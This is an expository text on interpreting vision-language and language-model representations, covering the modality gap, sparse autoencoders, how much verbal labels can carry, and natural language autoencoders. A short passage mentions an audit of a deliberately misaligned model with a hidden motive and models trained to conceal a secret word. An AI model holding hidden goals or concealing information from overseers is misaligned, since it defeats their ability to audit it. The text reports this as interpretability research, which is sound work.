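People use "removing the gap" for several operations, and Sharma and Saxena compared four. *Projection* sets every embedding's coordinate along $v$ to zero, instead of subtracting the same amount from each. A variant then rescales each embedding to length 1. *Mean-centring* subtracts the average picture embedding from every picture embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding, in all directions, and also rescales the results. The table shows how each operation changed the results on three tasks. The last two columns use scales from 0 to 1.

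| Operation | Classification accuracy | Finding a picture's caption, or the reverse | Finding the partner in a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a fixed offset | −2.1 points | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Projection | −2.1 points | −0.07 | +0.14 |
| Projection and rescaling | −9.1 points | −0.14 | +0.12 |
| Full mean-centring | +2.5 points | −0.01 | +0.17 |

Every operation helped in searches that can return both pictures and texts, because the gap otherwise makes almost anything in the query's own modality rank above the query's true match. Labelling is closer to classification, where the candidates are all words.

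Rescaling after projection does damage because it scales different words by different amounts. In the example above, removing the coordinate leaves "dog" with a length of 0.87 and "fur" with 0.84. Dividing their scores by these lengths increases the lead of "fur" from 0.02 to about 0.05 for the same picture. In the caption task, projection and rescaling lowered average recall (the share of searches that found the right item) from 0.85 to 0.71. Correcting for the unequal lengths raised it back to 0.84, so projection had left most of the information intact.

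Mean-centring works differently. With $\mu_x$ for the average picture and $\mu_t$ for the average text, the score before rescaling is

$$(x - \mu_x) \cdot (t - \mu_t) = x \cdot t - \mu_x \cdot t + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every word. Each word therefore loses whatever score it would get against the average picture. A word like "image", which fits almost anything, loses more than "otter" does. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect penalise stock phrases for the same reason, and this may be why mean-centring improved classification when the other operations made it worse. The gain also appears in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, where centring raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 2 points across six models.

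Mean-centring is probably the best of the four for labelling, but its effect depends on which pictures go into the average. When the same researchers applied averages from LAION to COCO, the distance between the two modalities in the smaller CLIP model fell only from 0.81 to 0.35, whereas on LAION itself it fell almost to zero. The size of the effect is also hard to predict for a new model. Sharma and Saxena used measurements from a model they had not studied before to predict how it would respond. They got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, but only one of seven observed values fell within their predicted range.

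### A shift that keeps the ranking

Chowers and colleagues found a way to narrow the gap that leaves the ranking of words alone. They first find the directions in which the words differ from one another and put these in the columns of a matrix $V$. They then take the gap vector $g$, the difference between the two averages, and remove the part that lies in those directions:

$$g' = g - VV^{\top} g.$$

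Finally, they move all the words towards the pictures by $g'$. Every word has the same coordinate along $g'$, so the move changes a picture's squared distance to every word by the same amount, and its nearest word stays the same. Subtracting a fixed offset along $v$ changed the label in the example because "dog" and "fur" had different coordinates along $v$. A vocabulary of 20,000 words will normally vary at least slightly in every direction of a 512-dimensional space, so for long word lists the shift can be at right angles to the main differences between words, but not to all of them.

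The benefit of this shift is more stable labels. In a March 2026 study, Chowers and colleagues give the example of a picture that CLIP labels "dog" when the candidates begin "a photo of a" and "frog" when they begin "photograph of the". Changing the template can lower such models' accuracy by more than 6%. Chowers and colleagues proved that a wider gap makes label changes like this more likely when small random errors affect the words' embeddings and the gap is at right angles to the differences between words.

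Suppose, for example, that a picture and a word are 0.8 apart along the gap, and noise moves the word 0.01 further away. The squared distance grows by $0.81^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.016$. Without a gap, the same noise would add only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. For embeddings of length 1, a 0.016 increase in squared distance lowers cosine similarity by 0.008, which is almost as large as the lead of "dog" over "fur" before the subtraction.

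In their experiments, closing the gap made the models' answers more stable when the researchers added random noise to the text embeddings or stored them with fewer digits. Accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also improved accuracy when text was rephrased in multiple-choice questions about pictures. Rephrasing is a harder case for the theory because it mostly moves a text's embedding in directions in which texts already differ. But if CLIP's best word for a feature is wrong, the added stability makes CLIP more likely to give the same wrong word next time.

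### Features that only one modality activates

The other possibility, that pictures hold content with no counterpart in text, seems to get support from SAEs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and a fourth model, AIMv2. For each feature $k$ they computed a modality score,

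$$\frac{\bar z_k^{\,\text{img}}}{\bar z_k^{\,\text{img}} + \bar z_k^{\,\text{txt}}},$$

where $\bar z_k^{\,\text{img}}$ and $\bar z_k^{\,\text{txt}}$ are the feature's average activity for pictures and for texts. A *single-modality feature* has a score near 1 or 0, and a *shared feature* has a score near 0.5. In all four models most features were close to one of the extremes, and the most active features were almost all single-modality.

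An SAE may find a surfboard feature that no caption activates, even if text can express what the feature represents. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain how this can happen. Many of the single-modality features pointed in directions that were nearly useless for telling pictures from text. An SAE counts a feature as active only if its score passes a threshold or is among the highest for that input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.25 and that, in the surfboard direction, pictures of surfboards score 0.30 and captions about them score 0.22. The feature will then be active only for pictures, even though the captions score nearly as high.

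This doesn't explain every case, since many of the most active features did separate the modalities well. But single-modality features also came in related groups. A picture feature for surfboards, for example, was linked to a cluster of text features for different descriptions of surfboards, because they pointed in similar directions and were active for matching pictures and captions. Such a picture feature has a counterpart in text, but the SAE represents it as a separate feature.

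Rare features call for further caution. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random starting points, the 512 most active features matched closely across runs, with an average similarity of 0.92. The average for all 4,096 features was 0.16. Some of the rare features had clear meanings, such as yaks, but might not appear in another SAE. The same is true of a rare feature that seems to have no word.

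Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) showed in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* that a split list of features also produces bad labels. They trained a simple classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings of faces and used SAE features to explain its decisions. They labeled each feature with the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was most similar to the feature's direction. With an ordinary SAE, the labels of the features that contributed most included "cactus" and "heron". With an SAE trained to find shared features, the top labels were mostly phrases about blonde women and girls, which also showed that the classifier relied partly on gender.

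The score decomposition suggests one way a label like "cactus" could arise. If a feature's direction has a large coordinate along the gap, the term $\beta_x\beta_t$ can decide which word ranks first. For example, if the feature's coordinate is 0.8, a word with coordinate −0.45 gains 0.04 over a word with coordinate −0.50. This gain is unrelated to hair, and the differences in score between good and bad words are often no larger.

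### SAEs that look for shared features

Kaushik and colleagues proved that when matching pictures and captions have similar embeddings, an SAE never has to represent them with entirely separate features. If a list of features split this way can rebuild a set of pairs, another list can rebuild them with at least some overlap between the features of each picture and its caption. The new list has one extra feature for every pair in the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a short list of meaningful shared concepts.

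Their experiments are better evidence that such features exist. They added a term to the SAE's loss that is smaller when a picture and its caption use the same features:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2},$$

where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activities of feature $i$ for the picture and the caption. If both activate the same feature with strength 1, the term is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If they activate two different features, it is 2. In training they also hid the same random selection of features from both members of a pair, so that both had to choose from what was left.

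They then classified inputs by comparing each input's list of active features with the list for each class name. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 66% with an ordinary SAE and 84% with theirs, compared with 92% for CLIP's own embeddings. On a test of musical genres with CLAP embeddings, accuracy was 38% with the ordinary SAE and 67% with theirs, compared with 71% for CLAP itself. The ordinary SAE had evidently failed to align much of the content that music and text share.

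*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* starts from an explicit assumption about shared concepts. If a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same *energy*, meaning average squared activity, in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_k^2].$$

The researchers trained an *aligned SAE* by adding a small reward for similar feature lists within a pair. For a batch of $b$ pairs the loss is

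$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \cos\!\big(z_i^{\text{img}}, z_i^{\text{txt}}\big),$$

with the strength $\beta$ (here not a coordinate) at about 0.0001. Above 0.001, the SAE began to cheat by learning features that were active for every input.

An SAE with such a reward could invent shared features that the model doesn't have. To check this, the researchers built artificial embeddings from features they had chosen themselves, with similarities like those in CLIP. They then compared the activity of each feature the SAE found with that of the true feature it matched best, where 1 is a perfect match:

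| True features | Ordinary SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, with equal energy | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Different for each modality | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The ordinary SAE missed features that were truly shared and learned false single-modality features instead. When the features weren't shared, the aligned SAE did about as well as the ordinary one and didn't learn false shared ones. This is good evidence that an ordinary SAE can make a shared concept look like two separate ones. The aligned SAE was still far from perfect at 0.52, and real embeddings may not resemble either artificial dataset.

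The equal-energy assumption is also doubtful for the properties that matter most here. A feature for a colour that captions often leave out will be active for more pictures than captions, even though everyone has a word for that colour. The study allows for this by counting a feature as shared if pictures account for between 5% and 95% of its energy. That range is generous, but the researchers report that the exact cut-off made little difference.

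On real embeddings from the smaller CLIP model, the ordinary and aligned SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, at 0.141 and 0.163. They differed in how much of the agreement between pictures and captions came from pairs with at least one feature shared by both modalities, relative to pairs of single-modality features. This ratio was 0.33 for the ordinary SAE and 4.23 for the aligned one. Papadimitriou and colleagues' account, in which links between single-modality features connect the modalities, therefore describes what an ordinary SAE finds. The aligned SAE reconstructs the embeddings with similar error using shared features, so the links don't show that CLIP itself keeps image and text content separate.

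### Why one removal worked and another failed

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reports that deleting single-modality features from the aligned SAE's reconstructions closed the gap with little harm to retrieval, which suggests that these features contain little of what makes a picture match its caption. In the smaller CLIP model, the distance between the average picture embedding and the average text embedding fell from 0.72 to 0.04. A test based on each embedding's distance to nearby pictures then distinguished texts from pictures only 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. With mean-centring instead, the figure was still 99%, because giving two sets of embeddings the same average doesn't give them the same shape.

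Across six models, the share of LAION searches that ranked the correct match first fell by an average of 0.026. The one clear failure was in the smaller CLIP model, where the share fell from 0.88 to 0.76. On COCO the average drop was 0.052, and accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly.

Schrodi and colleagues had earlier run what sounds like the same experiment, with much worse results. They set to zero the few entries of the embedding whose averages differed most between pictures and texts, then rescaled the embedding. The gap shrank, but performance dropped sharply and only partly recovered as they removed more entries.

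The difference comes partly from what the two groups deleted. Each entry of an embedding usually contributes to many features, so setting one to zero also removes some shared content. With an SAE, a feature's whole direction can be deleted while the other features on the list stay the same. Schrodi and colleagues also rescaled what was left, and they say that deletion and rescaling together changed which texts lie closest to which pictures. Sharma and Saxena's results for projection and rescaling fit this explanation. When the later study also deleted entries on CLIP, a simple classifier could still separate every picture from every text.

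The two groups also measured harm against different baselines. Schrodi and colleagues used CLIP's original embeddings, while the later study used SAE reconstructions. For the smaller CLIP model, accuracy on ImageNet was 60% with the original embeddings and 35% with the reconstructions, before anyone deleted a feature. So the successful removal shows that the single-modality features the SAE found were mostly unnecessary for matching pictures with text, but it can't show the same for content that the SAE failed to reproduce.

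### What the picture-only features turned out to be

The most active single-modality features in the aligned SAEs were nearly constant. In the smaller CLIP model, the strongest text-only features pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two were ever active together, and nearly every text activated one of them. They were slight variations on a single signal that marks an input as text, as expected if most of the gap is an offset.

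Other single-modality features had recognisable subjects. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* shows picture-only features for badly cropped photographs, logos, covers, electronic devices, sports and famous people, and text-only features for news, holidays and lists of names. The cropping feature is easy to describe in words, but it probably has no counterpart in text because captions hardly ever mention cropping. Sports come up in captions all the time, so a sports feature that no text activates looks more like a split that the aligned SAE did not repair.

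A researcher who finds a picture-only feature should therefore consider whether the SAE's threshold, missing descriptions in the captions or a constant offset is the cause before concluding that the feature can't be described in words. Retraining the SAE with a reward for shared features can test whether the threshold is responsible. Writing the missing description and running it through the text encoder can partly test whether the captions are. If "a badly cropped photograph" activates the feature, the label is sound. If it doesn't, the text encoder may never have learned the phrase, and a person would have to judge the label from pictures.

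There is still some evidence of a deeper difference. The gallery includes a few features whose strongest examples had no obvious theme, and some of these may represent patterns without a name. Sharma and Saxena found that pictures and texts remained distinguishable after full mean-centring in 21 of 23 cases. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's nearest neighbours among the other classes, once using pictures and once using text, and counted how many pairs the two rankings put in opposite order. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, and in nine of their ten comparisons the share was between 49.6% and 50.8%. This is surprising, because cats should be near dogs in both rankings. If the result is reliable, no simple shift could make the picture and text representations match. Even then, arranging the same classes differently would not mean that pictures contain something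 words can't express.

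## How much a verbal description leaves out

Descriptions of pictures nearly always omit something, but they don't have to mislead. For example, "an animal on grass" is a true description of a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a lawn, though it leaves out the kind of animal, its colour and the fact that it is asleep. "A cat on grass" would be more specific but misleading.

The two faults pull against each other. Adding detail leaves out less but creates more chances to be wrong, and a method that only had to avoid falsehoods could give everything the same vague description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore measures how informative a true description $c$ is by

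$$I(c) = -\log_2 \mu(c),$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of a model's representations of which $c$ is true. "The model is processing text" is true of everything a language model represents while reading, so its score is 0. A description that is true of one representation in eight scores 3.

### The most a label can hold

These scores are in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one word from a list of $n$ gives at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a label from Sparse CLIP's vocabulary of 98,619 words carries at most about 16.6 bits. If some words come up more often than others, the average label carries less.

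A basic theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, extends this limit to anything made from the label. In plain words, processing a message can't add information about its source. If a picture $X$ leads to a word $W$, and a program makes a new picture $Y$ from $W$ alone, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;W) \le \log_2 98{,}619 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. An image generator given the word "dog" may draw every hair, but the details of those hairs come from its training, not from the dog in the original photograph.

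For comparison, a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers takes up 12,288 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. Much of that may be noise or repetition, so the loss may be smaller than these figures suggest. Longer descriptions can also carry more information. A text of 500 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), each from a list of 100,000, could carry up to about 8,300 bits, though ordinary English carries far less because most sequences of tokens mean nothing.

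A single word can carry enough information to identify a feature without describing it. Sparse CLIP has 55,296 features, so giving each one its own word takes only 15.8 bits per word. Even if the words were assigned at random, anyone with a list of the pairings could find the right feature from its label, but the label would give no idea of what the feature responds to.

### When an omission matters

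An omission does harm when two cases get the same description but call for different responses. "A pedestrian beside a road" is enough for sorting photographs by subject but not for deciding whether a car should brake, because it covers both someone walking away from the road and someone about to step into it.

A true description can also mislead someone who takes it to be complete. If a description of what a robot model represents mentions only a cup and a table, a reader may assume that the model represents nothing else important, even if it also represents a hand near the cup. Describing the cup more accurately wouldn't prevent this error.

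No single figure for the amount of information lost can show whether a description is good enough, because a count of bits doesn't reflect which distinctions a task requires. A description could lose 99% of the bits in an embedding and still be enough for one task, or lose 1% and leave out the only information that matters for another.

### From neurons to words and back

A *round-trip test* turns a representation into words, turns the words back into a representation or a picture, and measures how much survives. Whatever survives must have been in the words or in the general knowledge of the model that reads them. If something is lost, the test doesn't show why. The writer may have left it out, the reader may not have used it, or the language may have no good way to express it.

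The fullest test of this kind that involves pictures concerns the brains of monkeys. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied two areas of the macaque visual cortex. Neurons in V1, an early stage of visual processing, respond mostly to simple properties such as the angle of an edge. Those in V4, a later stage, respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The researchers used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings from monkeys to predict how each neuron responds to a picture. They kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, which left 438 in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). For each neuron, they then followed these steps:

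1. Predict the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and take the 15 with the strongest responses. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, also take the 15 with the weakest.
2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a multimodal language model, write a detailed caption for each picture, covering colours, textures, positions and lighting.
3. Have Gemini read the captions, without the pictures, and write a short description of what drives or suppresses the neuron.
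4. Turn the description into several prompts for an image generator, Imagen 4.0.
5. Shift, rotate and resize the new pictures to get the strongest or weakest predicted response, and compare it with the responses to the ImageNet pictures.

The table gives the share of neurons for which the best new picture reached each target. For the last column, the researchers adjusted random pictures in the same way.

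| Area and target | Pictures made from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| V4, response in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, response in the top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, response in the bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, response in the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, response in the top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, response in the bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

For most of these neurons, a short paragraph clearly captures much of what drives them. But the targets are easier than they may sound, because the top 5% of 1.2 million pictures is 60,000 pictures, while each description came from only 15, and one good picture per neuron was enough. The descriptions also often left out a shape's position, size or angle. The adjustments in the last step supplied that information, so the results depend on the search as well as the descriptions.

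The results also depend on the digital twins, because Lad and colleagues have not yet shown the new pictures to a monkey. The training data of Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin overlap heavily with ImageNet, and the method may work less well for other kinds of pictures.

### What the words lost

Lad and colleagues also tested whether descriptions preserve the relations between neurons. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was according to the predicted neural activity and according to various embeddings, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean the similarities rise and fall exactly together.

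| Compared with neural activity | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original pictures | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Embeddings of the detailed captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Embeddings of the short descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings of pictures made from the descriptions | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Neural responses to those pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Replacing pictures with captions lowered the correlation in both V1 and V4. Shortening the captions to a description did not lower it further in V4, but more than halved it in V1. Turning the descriptions back into pictures recovered part of the loss.

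By the data-processing inequality, the new pictures can't contain more information about the original ones than the descriptions did. Two descriptions might share much of their wording and still produce pictures that look nothing alike. The recovery probably occurs because the text embeddings group descriptions by different similarities from those that affect visual neurons. If so, a low correlation between text embeddings and neural activity understates how much information the words contain.

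The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap comes from a limit of language or of the models they used. They also leave open why suppression was so much harder to describe in V1. Written text may seldom specify properties such as exact angles, the models may fail to describe or draw them, or language may be too coarse. Very different pictures may also suppress the same neuron, in which case one description can't cover them all.

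The last explanation seems more plausible than a lack of words, because descriptions of what drives V1 neurons worked about as well as those for V4. English can also specify an angle to any precision, as in "a bar tilted 37 degrees from the vertical". For a property like angle, the problem is more likely that a model doesn't write the phrase or can't draw what it describes.

Text seems to be an inefficient way to store a picture's appearance. *Visual Lexicon* (2024) describes a method that gives an image generator learned vectors in place of words. The 16.6-bit ceiling doesn't apply to these vectors, because they are made of continuous numbers rather than chosen from a word list. Even with a single vector, the method scored better on FID than De-Diffusion, an earlier method that turns pictures into ordinary text and back. But FID measures how closely two sets of pictures match in their overall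 statistics, not how closely each picture matches its own copy, and a better text-writing model might narrow the difference.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used the round trip to train a model to write descriptions. Their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applies the method to language models, which produce a vector of internal activity at each token they read. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a vector $h$ in the place where a word's vector would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs $z$ about it. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and produces a vector $\hat h$.

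Training lowers the squared distance $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better copy. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance was lost. That doesn't show how much of importance was lost, because a small part of a vector can decide what a model does next. The measure also ignores the vectors' original lengths, since the researchers first scaled them all to length 1.

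The objective doesn't require the text to be true or readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each vector, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from where it started. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the verbaliser wasn't relying much on a code hidden in the exact wording.

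The descriptions contain a lot of invented detail. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a description that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% about details. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

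Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce these errors by penalising false claims throughout training. The verbaliser made fewer errors, apparently by becoming vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA named two universities that the passage didn't mention. The penalised one gave a less misleading but also less detailed description of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the penalty only briefly at the end of training improved accuracy with a much smaller increase in vagueness.

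### A good copy from a bad description

A high FVE can come from quoting the text. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported on an NLA that receives the vectors of 12 consecutive tokens and must rebuild the last one. Its descriptions contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied word for word from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8, so much of the NLA's score could come from quotation. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem yet, because the NLA did about as well as the ordinary one on most other tests.

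A high FVE is also possible when nearly everything in the description is false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started training an NLA on a small language model with false summaries written by Claude. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from honest summaries. Only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were accurate, though the second NLA's accuracy was also low, at 7.6%. One likely reason for the high FVE is that even the false summaries usually quoted the final token correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of the honest summaries about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67.

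Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method. In one of their examples, a description links a vector to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to identify the vector. If the second half instead said, wrongly, that the model was trying to guess the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. The score depends on how well a description identifies a vector, so it can't show that the vector plays the role described.

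Denamganaï tested part of this argument in October 2026, using an NLA's own reconstructor to compare descriptions. Descriptions of the right vector led to a better reconstruction than descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. But when the original description was compared with a copy in which one claim had been made false, the original led to a better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is just 1.5 standard errors above chance. Denamganaï used one NLA and 35 such pairs, and assumed that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true. They often aren't, so some pairs may have compared two false descriptions.

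Editing the descriptions provides the best evidence that they capture more than an identity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the NLA's description included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activity. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

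Šekrst and Geld reply that the intervention tested the description, and that the reconstruction score played no part. They seem to be right, but an NLA can still suggest a hypothesis that nobody would have thought of, and its reconstructor can help to set up an experiment that tests it. Without such an experiment, a high FVE is little reason to believe any particular sentence in the description.

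### The model's knowledge or the describer's

A language model that describes a vector can add facts from its own knowledge. If it recognises from the vector that the text is about France, it can say that the currency is the euro whether or not the vector contains that fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using two older methods that answer questions about a vector. *Privileged information* here means information that someone can get from a model's internal activity but not from its inputs and outputs.

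The first test used factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as what currency a country uses. LIT, the better of the two methods, was right 64% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The same language model did just as well when it read only the input text, without access to internal activity. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method reveals anything about the model under study.

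Next, they trained the model under study on facts about made-up people with made-up foods, sports and countries, which the describing model had never seen. Both methods got every question wrong, but that could also mean that the vectors didn't contain the answers. The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. When the describing model had learned the facts and the model under study had not, the two methods gave the "correct" answer to between 12% and 50% of the questions, depending on the method and the kind of fact, and those answers could only have come from the describing model.

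Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, whose verbalisers start as copies of the model under study, with the same knowledge. That shared knowledge makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so information about the motive may already have been in its weights. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what a particular vector contained.

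A cleaner test uses models with a secret word. As *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, researchers train a copy of a model to hint at a word without ever saying it, then use a verbaliser that has only seen the original model and so doesn't know the word. The user's message is the same whatever the word is, so copying the message can't reveal it. Bazzani and Mossing ran this kind of test on 20 models, taking the vector from just before the answer begins, when the model has not yet given any hints. Their NLAs revealed secret words, and did so more often as training went on, so at least some of what NLAs write comes from the vector itself.

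### No version yet for images or sound

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a natural language autoencoder for the internal activity of an image or sound model. Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens finds words that resemble a visual token but doesn't try to rebuild the token from them. An earlier method, *Language Quantized Autoencoders*, turns a picture into a series of tokens from a language model's vocabulary and rebuilds the picture from them. But it encodes the picture itself rather than another model's representation of it, and its objective rewards useful tokens whether or not they describe the picture accurately.

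An NLA for an image encoder would have the advantage that most photographs contain no text, so the verbaliser could rarely achieve a good reconstruction by quoting. Šekrst and Geld's argument would still apply, because a false detail that helped to locate an image vector would earn the verbaliser the same reward as a true one.

### Relations that the text encoder loses

Information can also be lost after someone has found the right words. A CLIP-based labelling method compares a picture with the embedding of a phrase, which may leave out part of the phrase's meaning. In October 2026, Garg and Shani tested this in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, using captions made from a collection of annotated pictures. They changed one colour in a caption, such as "red" to "blue", or one spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath".

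They trained a simple classifier to recognise the colour or relation from CLIP's embedding of the original captions, then tested whether it gave the new answer for the changed captions. Their score is the share of correct answers minus the share expected by chance. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier only on a count of the words in each caption.

| What the classifier received | Colour | Spatial relation |
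|---|---|---|
| CLIP's embedding of the whole caption | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP's vectors for the changed word only | 0.917 | 0.930 |

CLIP's embedding kept 94% of the word-count score for colour but only 19% for spatial relations. The last row is close to the highest possible score, so the text encoder does represent the word "beneath" where it occurs. The encoder loses the relation when it combines the whole caption into one embedding, which is the only part CLIP compares with pictures.

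These captions had up to five sentences, and labels are usually shorter, so tests with only the edited sentence are probably a better guide to how CLIP processes labels. In those tests, CLIP kept 98% of the word-count score for colour and 52% for relations. SigLIP and larger versions of CLIP showed the same pattern on the full captions.

Word counts are also a low standard, because "cat on mat" and "mat on cat" have the same word counts. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings to tell original captions from ones with the two things swapped was right 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even that figure may overstate what CLIP represents about word order, since the original order is usually more plausible.

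This helps in one case with the question that Lad and colleagues left open. Both "a cup on a table" and "a cup beneath a table" are clear to any reader, so if CLIP can't choose between them, the problem isn't a missing word. The picture encoder may also have represented the relation well. A person or a language model that compares the picture with the phrases directly could still find the right label, but a method that relies on CLIP's similarity scores may not.

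## Concepts that have no word

In most of the examples so far, suitable words existed but the labelling method failed to find or use them. For example, the list of candidates didn't include "otter", and CLIP's text encoder lost the difference between "on" and "beneath". An *unnamed concept* is a consistent pattern that a model represents but that has no established word, so a longer list of words wouldn't help. But people can still describe many of these patterns, so it matters why the word is missing.

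### Four reasons for a missing word

Some patterns have no single word but can be described in a phrase that is easy to understand. For example, one of the picture-only features in the aligned SAEs responded to badly cropped photographs, for which English has no everyday noun.

Other patterns need a phrase that only experts understand. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early step is to find *zero-crossings*. Across a blurred edge, brightness rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The slope increases until the middle of the edge and then decreases, so the change in slope passes through zero there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), the average perceiver clearly has no concept of a zero-crossing, although Marr's theory uses that concept to describe what their visual system represents.

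People can also recognise things they can't describe. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but it is extremely hard to describe a face well enough for someone else to recognise it, as Majid, Roberts and colleagues point out in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (2018).

Finally, people may be unable to perceive a pattern. Suppose a feature responds to photographs in which every second pixel is one step too bright on a 256-step scale. Nobody would see the difference, although one sentence is enough to describe it.

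Two tests would help to tell these situations apart. In one, people read a description of a feature and then sort new inputs into those that activate it and those that don't. In the other, they get no description but see or hear some examples first. The likely results are:

| Pattern | Sorting from a description | Sorting after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Badly cropped photographs | Anyone can | Anyone can |
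| Zero-crossings | Experts can | Many people can, because they coincide with visible edges |
| A particular face | Hardly anyone can | Most people can |
| Slightly brighter pixels | Anyone who can measure pixels can | Nobody can |

Only the face is clearly a problem with language. The problem with the pixels is human eyesight, and a description in words is more useful there than any number of examples.

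### More shades than colour words

Philosophers of perception have a long-running debate about whether people can experience things for which they have no concepts. A concept, in this debate, is a component of a thought, such as "dog" in the thought that the dog is asleep. Gareth Evans started much of the discussion in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) by asking whether people really have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke and others developed this into the *fineness-of-grain argument*, which goes roughly as follows:

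1. People can see that two very similar shades, such as red₂₇ and red₂₉, are different.
2. If they can see the difference, their experience represents the two shades differently.
3. Most people have no concept of red₂₇ or red₂₉. They would judge both to be red.
4. If experience could represent only what people have concepts for, it would represent both shades in the same way.
5. So experience can represent things for which people have no concepts.

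Philosophers call what such experiences represent *nonconceptual content*. Some have made the same argument about music. Peacocke also pointed out that a person can see exactly how far away something is without seeing the distance in inches or centimetres.

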